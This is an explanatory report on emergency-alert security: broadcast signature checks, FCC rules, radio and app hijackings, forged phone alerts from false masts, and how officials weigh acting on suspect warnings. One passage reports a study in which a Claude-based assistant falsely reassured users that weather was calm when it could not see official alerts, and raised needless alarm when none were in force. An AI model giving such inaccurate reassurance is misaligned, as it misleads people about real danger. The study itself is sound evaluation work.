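The model assumes that people keep an accurate count of fakes, which they almost certainly don't. In the headline experiment, accuracy ratings stayed the same when the share of false headlines rose from 17% to 83%, although readers who kept count should have become far more doubtful of each headline. Residents also have a poor idea of how many honest false alarms their county has had.

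People probably remember a few striking events instead. The resident of Carnation, Washington, who no longer trusts the dam siren now leaves town every Wednesday, according to Nautilus, and calls the siren "a trigger". For someone like her, one terrifying false alarm outweighs years of ordinary ones. If residents gave one vivid fake the weight of ten, then at one fake per 20 genuine messages, the share who act in the model would fall to about 35% instead of 49.5%. A dull storm post that people scroll past may carry no weight. A fake that made a town evacuate therefore deserves more attention from an authority than a thousand posts that nobody acted on.

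**Some people also see more fakes than others.** Suppose there is still an average of one fake per 20 genuine messages, but a tenth of the city sees all the fakes. Those people see ten fakes per 20 genuine messages, and the share of them who act falls from 52% to 35%, while everyone else acts as before. Across the city, about 1,700 fewer people per 100,000 act, compared with 2,500 fewer when everyone sees the same number of fakes. But the harm all falls on one group, which might be a neighbourhood that gets most of its news from the same few chat groups, and a survey of the whole city could easily miss the drop there.

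The effect of a fake also depends on where its viewers are. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues point out that false information about a weather event can affect people's safety only if they are in the event's path, so most viewers of an AI-generated video of Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica in 2025, were never at risk from believing it. People nearby can sometimes recognize a fake immediately. Residents of Dubai who saw an AI-generated picture of the Burj Khalifa on fire after an Iranian attack knew that it was false. People can see the world's tallest building from their windows, but they could not check a report of a wildfire behind a ridge this way.

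*p* also differs between channels. The storm posts that Lead Stories described may outnumber real warnings in some people's Facebook feeds, while no AI-made fake is known to have arrived as a wireless alert on people's phones. If people judge each channel separately, *p* stays close to 1 for phone alerts, and the fakes on Facebook barely reduce the response to them. If people judge all warnings together, the fakes lower the response to phone alerts as well. The evidence on news is mixed. In survey experiments in the United States, reminders about misinformation reduced trust in social media and increased trust in newspapers. But the German readers who took the AI quiz trusted newspapers, broadcasters and social media all slightly less.

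If people do judge each channel separately, fakes would mainly reduce trust in the detailed advice, such as evacuation maps, that authorities post on social media.

### The price of a quick check

In the model, people who can't tell a fake from a real warning have to accept the lower *p*. In practice, they can check the county's website or turn on the radio. If the check is reliable, *p* returns to 1 for messages that pass it, and the share who act on real warnings returns to 52%. But checking takes time, so some of those people will act too late.

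Whether checking before acting is worthwhile depends on how common fakes are. Suppose acting costs a woman a tenth of the loss it would prevent (*C*/*L* = 0.1), and she would act on the message if she couldn't check it. Checking saves her the cost *C* each time the message is a fake, but she suffers the loss *L* each time the danger is real and the delay makes her too late. With one fake per 20 genuine messages, the expected saving and loss balance when the delay adds about a 2% chance of being too late. Above that, she should act first and check afterwards. With one fake for every genuine message, she could accept an added risk of up to 38%.

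At the rates of forgery seen so far, checking before acting makes sense when there are hours to spare, but seldom when there are only minutes. The calculation also shows that fakes could cause harm even if nobody ignores a warning, because people who think fakes are much more common than they are will accept delays that are not worth the risk.

All this assumes that the check gives the right answer, which depends on where people look. A chatbot that can't see official alerts is a poor choice. Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, tested an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude on 69 real US weather alerts. Without access to the alerts, the assistant suggested that conditions were calm in 26 cases, or 38%. It never denied that there was an alert, which makes the mistake harder to notice. Instructing it to disclose that it couldn't see alerts did not help,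 as it then gave 31 falsely reassuring answers. One person labelled all the answers, so the exact counts may be slightly off, but the false reassurance disappeared when the assistant received the alerts.

Even with the alert data, the assistant given a neutral prompt raised some alarm in 28 of 32 cases where no alert was in force. Someone who used it to check a forged warning would usually have come away more worried. A version with more careful instructions raised no alarm in any of those cases, so the fault can be corrected, but a resident in a hurry cannot tell which version she is using.

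## Authenticating broadcast alerts

Residents who stop to check a warning use time they may need to reach safety. A radio or television station can automatically check an alert's digital signature before broadcasting it, with almost no delay for listeners. In the United States, though, only alerts that arrive over the internet have signatures. Stations also pick up alerts from one another's broadcasts, and their receivers have no reliable way to tell who first sent those. In 2025, intruders bypassed both routes by taking over the equipment that carries a station's sound to its transmitter.

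### Two routes into a station

Each station has a receiver that collects CAP alerts over the internet from IPAWS, FEMA's gateway, and converts them into tones and speech. The FCC requires the receiver to be a purpose-built, certified device.

The older route, in which stations relay alerts to one another, uses only sound. The sender first plays a header three times. The header is a burst of tones that describes the alert, including a six-digit code for the state, the county and, if needed, the part of the county. An attention signal of 8 to 25 seconds follows, and then the spoken message.

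FCC rules require stations to use the CAP version of an alert when it is available. They must also add the older codes when they broadcast it, so that stations further down the chain can recognise it. A signed alert therefore loses its signature at the first station that broadcasts it. Many alerts never had a signature that a station could check. According to the National Association of Broadcasters (2026), the trade body for US radio and television stations, most EAS alerts come from the National Weather Service, which transmits them over its own radio network in the older format.

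### How a receiver checks a signature

Suppose a county tells people to leave Mill Road by 6 p.m. and sends the alert through IPAWS. The check then works like this:

1. The gateway runs the message through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of characters. If someone changed "6 p.m." to "8 p.m.", the calculation would give a completely different string.
2. The gateway encrypts this string, the hash, with a private key, which is a secret number that only FEMA should have. The encrypted hash is the signature, and the gateway sends it with the message.
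3. The station's receiver already has the gateway's digital certificate, a file that contains the matching public key and identifies its owner. The receiver makes sure that the certificate is genuine and has not expired.
4. The receiver decrypts the signature with the public key, which gives it the hash that the gateway calculated.
5. The receiver calculates its own hash from the message that arrived and compares the two. If they match, the message is unchanged and its signer had the private key, so the receiver accepts it. If they differ, the receiver rejects it.

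The county also has to sign its alert when it submits it to the gateway. IPAWS stores the public keys of all 2,000-plus authorities that use it, so a station needs only the gateway's certificate to check an alert from any of them.

Genuine alerts can also fail the signature check. Digital Alert Systems (2026), which makes EAS receivers, lists expired certificates, incorrectly set clocks and changes made after signing among the known causes. If a state agency corrected a spelling mistake in a signed alert before passing it on, every receiver would reject the alert.

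There is also a large gap in the rules. Since 2018 the FCC has required stations to reject a CAP alert with an invalid signature, but they may still broadcast one with no signature at all. A guard who turned away people with forged passes but admitted anyone without a pass would be about as useful. The FCC left the gap because many state and local authorities were not yet using IPAWS or signatures, and it now proposes to close it:

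| What arrives at the station | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| CAP alert with a valid signature | Station may broadcast it | Same |
| CAP alert with an invalid signature | Station must reject it | Same |
| CAP alert without a signature | Station may broadcast it | Station must reject it |
| Relayed alert in the older format | No signature to check | Same |

For relayed alerts, the receiver checks only the codes, comparing them with its settings and with recent alerts to drop duplicates. These tests show whether an alert is in the right form and meant for the area, but a copied header would pass them as easily as a real one. EAS is therefore "only as secure as its weakest link", as the FCC says, and a false alert from one station can spread to others.

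### What intruders have exploited

In a 2013 hoax, television viewers in several states received what looked like a real alert announcing that "the bodies of the dead are rising from their graves", according to the FCC's *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026). The likely weakness was unchanged factory passwords. Jonah Kibin, a former broadcaster, told the FCC that these passwords are widely available online and have led to several high-profile intrusions. The National Television Association acknowledged that many stations had never changed theirs.

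In Jefferson County, Washington, cable subscribers received a false alert about a "radiological hazard", which was more believable than a zombie alert and harder for people to check for themselves. Intruders had broken into alerting equipment that the cable company had connected to the internet. Such exposure was common. REC Networks, which advises small radio stations, told the FCC that it had found 730 servers where anyone on the internet could reach the login page of one make of EAS receiver.

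The radio hijackings of 2025 exposed a weakness outside the alerting equipment. Infosecurity Magazine's *FCC Warns of Hackers Hijacking Radio Equipment For False Alerts* reports that intruders targeted Barix network audio devices, which stations use to send sound to their transmitters, and replaced the stations' programmes with their own audio. The attacks affected several stations in Texas and Virginia. In Houston, racist audio replaced KFNC's commentary on an American football game on 23 November, according to Radio Ink's *FCC Issues Cybersecurity Warning After Houston Barix Hack* (2025). Backup equipment is easy to neglect because staff seldom use it, and in Richmond, Virginia, intruders hijacked a public radio station's backup audio feed.

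Some of the intruders also played the EAS attention signal, which people are supposed to hear only before an official warning or a test (Satter and Vicens, 2025, *FCC says hackers hijack US radio gear to send fake alerts, obscenities*). Even when a racist song follows and nobody believes there is an emergency, listeners may learn from the hijacking that the signal can be meaningless.

None of these intruders needed to break any cryptography, and stations might have stopped them by following long-standing advice. The trade press reported in 2016 that Barix had told customers to set new passwords and use firewalls after similar hijackings. The FCC urged stations to secure their equipment in April 2020, August 2022 and November 2025, but successful attacks continued into 2026.

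Signature checks would probably not have prevented any of these incidents. An intruder who controls a station's alerting equipment can start an alert from it, so there is no incoming message to check, and one who controls the audio feed bypasses that equipment. Stations therefore have to keep intruders out of their equipment before signatures can help much.

### What the FCC has required since September 2026

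The FCC adopted three security rules on 25 June 2026. They took effect on 29 September, according to the Federal Register (2026), and apply to every broadcaster, cable system and satellite service that takes part in EAS:

- **Passwords.** Stations must replace factory passwords before they use the equipment on air. New passwords need at least 15 characters, with no dictionary words, and staff may not use them for anything else. Stations may instead use another login method that is secure enough, such as one-time codes.
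- **Patches.** Stations must promptly install the security updates that manufacturers issue, although they may test them first. In the 2023 national test, about 23% of EAS units had outdated software or were so old that the manufacturer no longer updated them regularly.
- **Firewalls.** Stations must use a firewall or a separate network so that only authorised people and devices can manage the equipment remotely.

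The rules also cover the link between studio and transmitter and any remotely managed equipment that can insert sound into a programme. NCTA, the cable industry's trade association, had wanted to limit the rules to EAS equipment, but the FCC refused. The 2025 hijackings support that decision, because the intruders took over audio devices that the narrower rules would not have covered.

The FCC estimates that about 25,800 participants will each need ten hours a year to comply, at a total cost of $26 million, or roughly $1,000 each. To justify the cost, it calculates that the rules would pay for themselves if they prevented a disruption of 0.00009% of the US economy. This threshold is low because the economy is so large. Almost any rule costing $26 million would look worthwhile when compared with $30 trillion. The calculation doesn't show how much disruption the rules will prevent.

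A 2022 proposal would have gone much further, requiring yearly certification of a security plan, notice to the FCC of break-ins, login with more than one proof of identity, and wiping old devices before disposal. Broadcasters objected to the expense, and National Public Radio thought the FCC had underestimated the cost by a factor of ten or more. The FCC dropped these parts and closed the proposal.

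Two of these omissions are important. Digital Alert Systems had warned that second-hand receivers can still contain their previous owner's settings and login details, which a buyer could misuse. The new rules make stations responsible for updating second-hand equipment but don't require sellers to wipe it. The FCC also decided not to require reports of unauthorised access while CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, prepares reporting rules for critical infrastructure. A break-in that puts nothing on air may therefore go uncounted, which would make it harder to tell whether the rules are working.

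Enforcement may be the larger problem. Aaron Read, a radio engineer, told the FCC that station owners either don't know about the risks or are "gambling that the FCC will never actually enforce any rules against them". Native Public Media, which represents tribal radio stations, said its members lack the money and expertise to manage security. Those stations may have nobody to do the work the rules require, even though it is simple.

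### The proposal to reject unsigned alerts

In the same document, the FCC proposed that stations reject every CAP alert without a valid signature. The proposal is not yet a rule. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Comment and Reply Comment Dates* (2026) set deadlines of 31 August 2026 for comments and 29 September for replies, and there was no sign of a decision by early December. Stations would have twelve months after publication to comply, so the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

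The proposal has broad support. Digital Alert Systems favours it and says its current receivers already have a setting to reject unsigned alerts, so many stations would only have to switch it on. The company sells these receivers, but the FCC also expects the change to be technically simple, because all EAS equipment must already be able to check signatures. The FCC puts the one-time cost for the whole industry at no more than $13 million, including some other software changes.

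The main risk is that a receiver will reject a genuine alert. In the 2023 national test, 23 of 20,682 participants, or about one in 900, reported a problem with the alert's signature when they received it. According to Digital Alert Systems, 17 participants reported signature problems when they retransmitted the alert. The danger to the public is small because these failures are rare and there are other ways to receive the alert. A station that wrongly rejected the internet version might still get it from another station, and many of its listeners would also receive a phone alert.

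However, the test alert came through IPAWS, which signs everything it sends. Some states also have their own CAP networks outside IPAWS, and nobody knows how many of their alerts are unsigned. If a state network sent only unsigned alerts to 200 stations, all 200 would reject them on the first day of the new rule, nearly nine times as many failures as in the national test. Digital Alert Systems therefore wants the FCC to list these networks before the rule takes effect and to set a period for testing. It also wants a plan for handling signing failures without going back to unsigned alerts.

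The National Association of Broadcasters supports the rule but wants it phased in. It also suggests that receivers notify staff when a signature fails, instead of silently discarding the alert. If the alert is genuine, someone can then quickly find out why it failed, and if it is a forgery, the station can warn the authorities that someone is imitating them.

More recent figures may settle how often genuine alerts fail. The national test of 17 November 2026 was the first since 2023 (Langan, 2026, *Nationwide Emergency Alert System Test Set for November*), and the first reports suggested that it went smoothly (Langan, 2026, *Nationwide EAS Test Runs Without Major Hiccups*). But the FCC did not publish its detailed report on the October 2023 test until 2024, so signature figures for the new test may also take months.

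The FCC also proposes to let stations run their alerting functions as software instead of buying a separate device. The National Association of Broadcasters, which asked for this change, argues that engineers could install security updates remotely instead of visiting each device or sending it back to the manufacturer. Digital Alert Systems objects that software connected to a network gives attackers more ways to break in. Both have a commercial interest, since broadcasters would save money and Digital Alert Systems could lose sales. The proposal would require vendors to show that they had secured their software before selling it, but the FCC has not decided what proof it would accept.

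### Signing relayed alerts

For relayed alerts, the FCC has so far only asked whether signatures would be practical. The main difficulty is speed, because the older format transmits data as sound at about 65 bytes per second. A common type of signature is 256 bytes (2,048 bits) long, so sending it twice to guard against interference takes nearly eight seconds. An FCC advisory council calculated in 2018 that the full delay would be 8.6 seconds.

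Every station that relays the alert might have to add its own signature, so the delay could grow with each relay. Three stations would add about 26 seconds, roughly a twentieth of the average lead time of a tornado warning. Most people would not notice the delay, but some of those with no time to spare would reach shelter too late.

Digital Alert Systems proposes a shorter block of data, which stations would send after the header:

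| Part | Purpose | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Version and settings | Tells the receiver how to read the block | 2 |
| Message identifier | Lets the receiver recognise copies of the same alert | 12 |
| Key identifier | Tells the receiver which stored public key to use | 4 |
| Year | Helps prevent the reuse of an old alert | 2 |
| Signature | Lets the receiver check the signer and the header | 64 |
| Error check | Shows whether interference has damaged the block | 2 |

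The block is 86 bytes long. Most of the saving comes from a more compact type of signature. Stations also wouldn't have to send the certificate, because receivers would store the public keys. The company recommends sending the block three times so that a receiver can use any undamaged copy, and estimates that this would take 4 to 4.5 seconds. With three stations, the delay would be about 13 seconds. The FCC has asked whether a signature could replace part of the attention signal, which might remove most of the delay. The company already has its own version of this method, but says any manufacturer could use an open standard based on it.

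When a station converts a CAP alert to the older format, the original signature no longer matches because the new header is a different message with a different hash. Digital Alert Systems suggests that the station should sign a statement that it checked the original alert and converted it. The station's credential would allow it to relay alerts but not to issue its own.

Managing the keys may be harder than shortening the signature. Stations that get signed alerts through IPAWS need one certificate, but in a signed relay they would need one for every station and authority they might hear from. Certificates usually last a year, and stations need the internet to get new ones. If a hurricane cut the internet just after a neighbouring station had renewed its certificate, a receiver might reject that station's genuine alerts. Yet the FCC keeps the relay partly because it works without the internet.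 For this reason, Digital Alert Systems wants receivers to use stored keys. The FCC has also asked whether only a few stations in each state should be able to sign.

Even a well-designed system would protect few alerts at first. The National Association of Broadcasters points out that new equipment would bring limited benefits until the National Weather Service signs its alerts too. Older receivers would ignore the extra block and still accept unsigned alerts. The FCC also does not know whether the extra data would interfere with home weather radios, which respond to the same header codes.

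The company's signature covers only the header, and the FCC has asked whether an attacker could still change the spoken part. If so, a forger could add a realistic synthetic voice to a genuine header. To protect the whole alert, a signature would have to cover the speech too, which is difficult when each station receives and rebroadcasts the speech as ordinary sound.

Rejecting unsigned CAP alerts costs little and carries little risk once states have upgraded their own networks. Signing relayed alerts would cost more, could block genuine alerts in a disaster, and would still leave the spoken message unprotected. It makes sense for the FCC to require signatures on CAP alerts without waiting for a way to sign relayed ones. But while relayed alerts remain unsigned, the new rule will not protect the format that the weather service uses for most EAS alerts.

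### What a signature cannot stop

A valid signature shows that someone with the right key signed a message, but the message may still be wrong. Hawaii's mistaken missile alert of January 2018 came from an authorised sender, so a signature check would not have stopped it.

Someone who steals an authority's key or login details can also send alerts with valid signatures. FEMA can revoke the credential, but only after somebody notices the theft, which may not happen until the first false alert goes out. A false alert with a valid signature is in one way worse than an unsigned one, because staff have less reason to question it.

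A signature does not protect the receiver either. Digital Alert Systems warns that an intruder who has tampered with a receiver can delay or block a properly signed alert. A blocked alert may do more harm than a hoax, since people in danger would hear nothing. Some of Digital Alert Systems' own products were the subject of federal security advisories in 2013 and 2022.

The strength of a signature also depends on the mathematics behind it. On 5 December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now used on the internet. They named no algorithms, so it is unknown whether the weaknesses affect alert signatures. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should resist attacks by future quantum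 computers, were not affected.

The FCC had already asked in June whether alert signatures should use post-quantum cryptography. The change would add little delay to alerts sent over the internet, but it would be a serious problem for the relay because post-quantum signatures tend to be much longer. The shortest signature in ML-DSA, one of the US standards, is 2,420 bytes, which would take about 37 seconds to send once at the relay's current speed. A new signature for relayed alerts could therefore become outdated soon after stations had paid for it, unless engineers also found a faster way to send the data.

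Signatures also don't stop fakes outside the official channel, including all the AI-made ones described earlier, or alerts from a fake phone mast, which never pass through a broadcaster. Secure broadcasts can still help people who see such fakes, because if stations almost never transmit a false alert, a resident who finds a frightening notice online can turn on the radio and have good reason to trust what she hears. She can't tell whether an alert had a valid signature, though, because the receiver checks it before the broadcast and signed and unsigned alerts sound the same.

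## Protecting phone alerts, warning apps and sirens

Unlike a radio station's receiver, a phone can't check the signature on an alert from IPAWS. IPAWS signs the alert it sends to the carrier, but the carrier's masts broadcast the text without a signature, and phones in range display it as long as it has the right format. Someone operating a false mast, known as a false base station, could therefore put an alert on nearby phones without breaking into IPAWS.

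### Why phones show alerts without checking them

Every mast constantly broadcasts the system information that phones need to find and join the network. A phone must read this information before logging in, when it doesn't yet share a secret key with the network that could protect the broadcast. Cell broadcast carries emergency alerts in the same stream.

A single alert transmission can reach every phone in range at once, including phones that have no contract with the carrier. During a tsunami warning in Honolulu, the alert could reach a tourist from Japan, a resident whose contract has lapsed and a child with an old phone that has no SIM card. If phones showed alerts only after logging in to the network, the resident and the child would not get the warning, and the tourist would get it only if her carrier at home had an agreement with the one in Hawaii.

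### What the 4G and 5G experiments showed

*This is Your President Speaking* (Lee et al., 2019) gave the first practical demonstration of a forged wireless emergency alert on 4G. The forgery imitated the presidential alert, the only type that US users can't turn off. In *You have been warned* (2022), Bitsikas and Pöpper tested several types of forged alert on 5G and also tried to stop phones from receiving real ones.

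| | Lee and colleagues (4G) | Bitsikas and Pöpper (5G) |
|---|---|---|
| Phones that showed a forged alert | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Where the phones were | In a shielded box | In a laboratory, within 10 metres |
| Reach in public places | Estimated for a building and a stadium | Not measured |
| How long a phone stayed exposed | About 42 seconds | About 43 seconds, or at least 55 with a more complex attack |
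| Phones that missed a real alert | Not tested | 5 of 5 |

The experiments leave little doubt that ordinary phones of the time would display a forged alert. They are weaker evidence of how many people a forger could reach. Lee and colleagues estimated this without alarming anyone by measuring a harmless signal in a university building. They calculated that one false mast could reach phones in about a quarter of the building with a 90% success rate, or in about 18% of the building for phones in active use.

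In a simulation of a football stadium, four fake phone masts covered 49,300 of the 50,000 seats. With one phone in every seat and a 90% success rate, false alerts would reach about 44,000 phones. The simulation assumed that nobody was using their phone. At a real match many people would be filming or sending messages, so the number would probably be lower.

In a stadium, a forged alert about a bomb under the stand could cause panic because the crowd couldn't all leave at once. A similar alert in a suburb would reach a few streets, and residents could compare it with what people elsewhere had received.

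Blocking a real alert may be more dangerous than forging one. Bitsikas and Pöpper rated one blocking method as less complex than any of their forgeries. The effect lasted until the attacker stopped or the phone moved out of range, and it could also prevent emergency calls. People can photograph and report a forged alert, but they may never learn that a real one was blocked.

Both studies are several years old, and the 5G phones dated from 2018 to 2021. The equipment for the false mast in the 5G study cost about €2,000, so money would not deter many attackers. They would still need technical skill and a way to get the equipment close to their targets.

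### The dispute over carriers' duties

In 2022 the FCC proposed requiring carriers to take steps to ensure that phones display only valid alerts. In June 2026 it declined to adopt the proposal. AT&T and CTIA, the trade association for US wireless companies, had argued that international standards work was the best way to deal with false masts. ATIS, a telecoms standards organisation, doubted that an attack using a false mast would have a realistic chance of success.

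In 2016, an advisory council listed false masts among the risks to WEA, along with blocked alerts, altered alerts and break-ins at carriers. Nobody had reported a successful attack of any of these kinds since then, so the FCC preferred voluntary good practice to new rules.

The lack of reports is good evidence that nobody has sent a forged alert to a large crowd, because thousands of people would have seen it. It is weaker evidence against a forgery that reached only one café, and much weaker against blocked alerts. The FCC dropped a proposal that would have made carriers report break-ins, so it may not hear about unsuccessful attempts or small attacks.

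CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, calls Wireless Emergency Alerts "simple, secure" and points out that they come through IPAWS, the federal alerting system. That is a reason to trust the alerts carriers send, but a forger with a fake cell tower bypasses both IPAWS and the carrier. ATIS, an industry standards body, has a better argument, which is that nobody has shown the researchers' laboratory attack would work in a public place. Carriers would have to pay for any new requirement, so they and their trade bodies have a reason to play down the risk.

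No one who commented on the 2022 proposal supported a rule on false masts. In the later consultation, three alerting authorities and two individuals asked for stronger WEA security, including digital signatures that would protect an alert all the way to the phone. The FCC replied that none of them had adequately explained why the benefits would outweigh the costs.

### Where the standards work stands

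The standards work that the carriers prefer is done by 3GPP, the international partnership that writes the technical standards for mobile networks. 3GPP's *TR 33.809* (2023) examines possible defences against false base stations, including looking for signs of them in the signal measurements that phones send to the network. The report is a study, so carriers and phone makers do not have to follow it, and the FCC found no published update since 2023.

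The discussion has since moved to 6G. In August 2025 the South Korean carrier SK Telecom proposed at a 3GPP workshop that members restart the study for 6G and reuse as much of the 5G work as possible. Samsung, SK Telecom and InterDigital wrote in a draft for a February 2026 meeting, *System Information protection and base station authenticity/paging protection* (2026), that phones need to be able to verify system information. In a revised draft, they asked only "whether and how" to protect it, and the parts on threats and requirements were still marked "TBD". It is unclear whether the meeting approved the text.

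According to the timetable in a 3GPP webinar (2026), the 6G studies are due to continue into 2027. After that, members would have to write the standard, carriers build the networks and people buy new phones. Even if 3GPP agrees on a solution, most people will probably carry phones without it for years.

### What a stricter check would cost

Lee and colleagues built a working version of a signed phone alert. Their test receiver accepted only signed alerts, so it ignored forgeries. Signing added 68 bytes to the message, few enough to fit in one extra 82-byte page of the broadcast. A post-quantum signature of 2,420 bytes would need 30 such pages.

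The difficulty is deciding what a phone should do with an alert that has no valid signature. Bitsikas and Pöpper worked through the combinations:

| Network signs alerts | Phone rejects unsigned alerts | Forged alert appears | Phone may reject a real alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No (the current situation) | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | No |

An attacker could still block real alerts in all four cases. The last row also assumes that the phone has the right key. A tourist from a country where phones reject unsigned alerts would get no tsunami warning on her phone in a country where carriers don't sign them. The same would happen if the carriers signed their alerts but her phone had never received their keys.

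A rough calculation suggests that a strict signature check on phones would do more harm than good. In the 2023 US broadcast test, about one station in 900 reported a problem with the signature on a genuine alert. If phones had the same failure rate, a city with a million phones and ten real alerts a year would have about 11,000 missed alerts annually. A forged alert in the simulated stadium would reach 44,000 phones, so the check would prevent as many false alerts as it caused missed ones if such a forgery happened every four years. None is known to have happened so far. Missing a real warning is also usually worse than receiving a false one. The actual failure rate for phones could be quite different.

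Lee and colleagues suggest requiring signatures only for presidential alerts. These have a single sender, so phones would need very few keys. That would protect the alert that people can't turn off, but a forger could still imitate a tornado warning or a local evacuation order.

Phones could also show unsigned alerts but label them as unverified. Nobody would miss a real alert, but more people would stop to check before acting. Lee and colleagues warn that the label would need careful wording. It would make sense to add the label only after nearly all real alerts were signed, because otherwise people would see it on real alerts and learn to ignore it.

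Bitsikas and Pöpper propose a check that would not delay alerts. Phones would send the network a short fingerprint of each alert they receive, and the network could compare it with the alerts it had sent and tell users about a fake. The first people to see the fake would not be protected, but the correction could arrive within minutes. Checking the sender would not stop alerts that an authority sends by accident, such as Israel's in July 2026.

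### The attacks on Ukrainian and Russian apps

Attackers have had more success with warning apps. At about 10:48 p.m. on 1 November 2026, false warnings began appearing in Air Alert, Ukraine's official air-raid app, according to The Insider's *Hackers send nuclear attack alerts to app users in Russia and Ukraine* (2026). The messages warned of radiation, chemical hazards, street fighting in Kyiv and a strike with an Oreshnik, a ballistic missile that can carry nuclear warheads. i24NEWS's *False Alert* (2026) reports 122 alerts in less than ten minutes.

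The app had 6.6 million active users in January 2026. Antoniuk (2026) writes in *Russian and Ukrainian hackers hijack emergency apps* that the alerts looked genuine and came with the app's familiar voice. Nobody has reported that the intruders used AI, and they did not need to clone a voice that the app already supplied.

Ukraine's air force told people on Telegram within 15 minutes that the app appeared to have been hacked. It noted that the alerts were in Russian, although official messages must be in Ukrainian, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Ukraine, Russia emergency apps hacked to send out false nuclear alerts*, which carries a Reuters report. A chatbot could have translated the alerts into good Ukrainian in seconds, so people can't rely on that clue next time.

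The developers explained in 24 Канал's *Разработчики приложения "Воздушная тревога" дали подробный комментарий о взломе приложения* that the intruders had gained access to the control panel the duty operator uses to send alerts, not to anyone's phone. Signing each alert would probably not have helped, because the system would have treated the false alerts as the operator's own. The developers shut down the servers and the panel, and restored the main services within two hours. During that time, people who relied on the app could have missed a real missile warning, although sirens and other channels were still working.

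About three hours after the first Ukrainian alerts, intruders attacked the Russian emergencies ministry's app. Meduza's *Emergency alert apps hacked in Russia and Ukraine* (2026) quotes the false claim that "nuclear warheads" had been launched "across all regions" of the country. The messages also told people to stock up on food and shelter in basements. They reached residents of 33 regions, according to the newspaper Коммерсантъ's *Жителям 33 регионов сообщили о ядерной угрозе после кибератаки на МЧС* (2026), and similar messages appeared on the ministry's regional channels. The ministry admitted the hack but said its main warning system, including sirens, text messages and broadcasts, was unaffected.

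A group called Hitcore Corp claimed the Ukrainian attack, and a Kyiv-based group called DC8044 claimed the Russian one. Reuters could not verify who was responsible for either.

People in Kyiv seem to have stayed fairly calm. Two residents told Reuters they had quickly realised or suspected that the alerts were false, and one said his family and friends had not panicked either. Чиренко (2026), in *В ЦПД пояснили, навіщо хакери зламали додаток "Повітряна тривога"*, quotes a Ukrainian official who says that most people reacted calmly and that the attackers wanted to spread distrust. But i24NEWS writes that the alerts left many people unnerved. The evidence is thin, because officials in a war have reason to describe the public as calm, and people interviewed the next day already know that there was no missile.

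None of these accounts shows whether people responded less to the next real alert, but the app's developers may have useful data. They said that false rumours about viruses and stolen data were meant to make people delete the app, and they asked those who had done so to reinstall it. The number of people who deleted the app and never reinstalled it would be a better measure of lost trust than interviews, although some may have switched to another source of warnings.

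In 2023 the cybersecurity company Group-IB reported that hackers had sent a false warning of a nuclear bomb to some users of Red Alert, an Israeli rocket-warning app.

### Sirens

Late on 7 April 2017, all 156 outdoor warning sirens in Dallas, Texas, went off although there was no emergency. They sounded repeatedly for about an hour and a half. City officials concluded that someone had imitated the radio signal that activates the sirens. Thousands of people called 911, many of them to ask what was happening, and some callers waited several minutes for an answer.

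People can't tell from a siren why it is sounding, so a false one leads them to check other sources, including by phone. An authority can reduce the calls by quickly posting a message on its website and asking broadcasters to repeat it.

Sirens are easier to secure than phones because a city owns all its sirens and can give each one the key to an encrypted signal. Phone alerts also have to reach foreign visitors and people whose contracts have lapsed. Replacing old sirens costs money, and the city has to test every siren because one that can't decode the new signal will stay silent in a real storm. Sirens with loudspeakers need particular care because an intruder could use them to broadcast specific, dangerous instructions in a synthetic voice.

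### Choices for an alerting authority

A local authority can't change how phones handle alerts, but it can send each warning through at least two channels. This helps only if an attacker can't forge both in the same way:

| Channels | What could forge both at once |
|---|---|
| Phone and broadcast alerts, both sent through IPAWS | A stolen IPAWS login |
| App and sirens controlled from one panel | A break-in at that panel |
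| Phone alerts through IPAWS and a city app with a separate login | Nothing simple; the attacker would need to break into both |

Using both phone and broadcast alerts still protects against a false mast, because the mast can't make a radio station interrupt its programme. 24 Канал reports that the Ukrainian service combines the operator's panel, the apps and a siren system. An authority with a similar arrangement should therefore find out how much an intruder at the panel could control.

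France's FR-Alert system uses cell broadcast, as WEA does, and can also send text messages to phones in the affected area. European cell broadcast follows the same basic design as the American system, as Lee and colleagues note, so it has the same weakness. Someone who forged the broadcast would also have to imitate the text message. But text messages go to each number separately, which takes longer, and they don't reach phones without a subscription. If officials send both from one account, someone who stole the password could also send both.

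Authorities should not tell people to wait for both messages. Suppose each channel reaches 90% of residents and the two fail independently. Then 99% will receive at least one message, but only 81% will receive both. If everyone waited for both, 19% would not act on a real warning.

After the Ukrainian attack, the authority could also better protect the control panel by requiring a second proof of identity at login and a second person to approve each alert. A small county with one officer on duty at night may not find a second person in time to warn of a flash flood, so it might require approval only for rare messages, such as a nuclear warning. An automatic limit on alerts could have stopped most of the 122 sent in the attack, but an operator may need to warn many regions within minutes during a large missile attack. A limit on the number of different hazards in one area would interfere less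 with real warnings, because a city seldom faces radiation, a chemical leak and street fighting within ten minutes.

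## Checking a suspicious alert, image or report

Better security for official channels does not help with a picture that spreads on social media. A duty officer at a railway or a county may see such a picture late at night and have nobody near the scene to ask. Before trying to work out whether the picture is fake, the officer should compare the consequences of acting on a fake with those of ignoring real damage.

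### Whether to act or wait

Take the hoax picture of Carlisle Bridge, which stopped trains in Lancaster for an hour and a half. The real costs are unknown, so all the amounts here are invented. Suppose that stopping trains until engineers have inspected the bridge costs £50,000, and that a train running onto a broken bridge would cost £50 million. The rule is the same as for a resident who receives a warning. If *d* is the chance that the bridge is broken, stopping the trains is cheaper whenever

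*d* > £50,000 ÷ £50,000,000 = 0.1%

An officer who is 99% sure the picture is fake still faces a 1% chance that the bridge is broken. That is ten times the threshold for stopping trains, so they should stop.

Now suppose the officer can use the best image detector from a 2026 test, which caught 60% of fakes and wrongly called 1.6% of real photographs fake. Alternatively, a camera or a nearby worker could confirm the state of the bridge in 30 minutes instead of 90, which would cut the cost of stopping to about £17,000. These are the expected costs:

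| What the officer does | 1% chance of damage | 5% chance of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the trains running | £500,000 | £2,500,000 |
| Stops them for 90 minutes | £50,000 | £50,000 |
| Stops them for 90 minutes unless the detector calls the picture fake | £28,000 | £61,000 |
| Stops them for 30 minutes | £17,000 | £17,000 |

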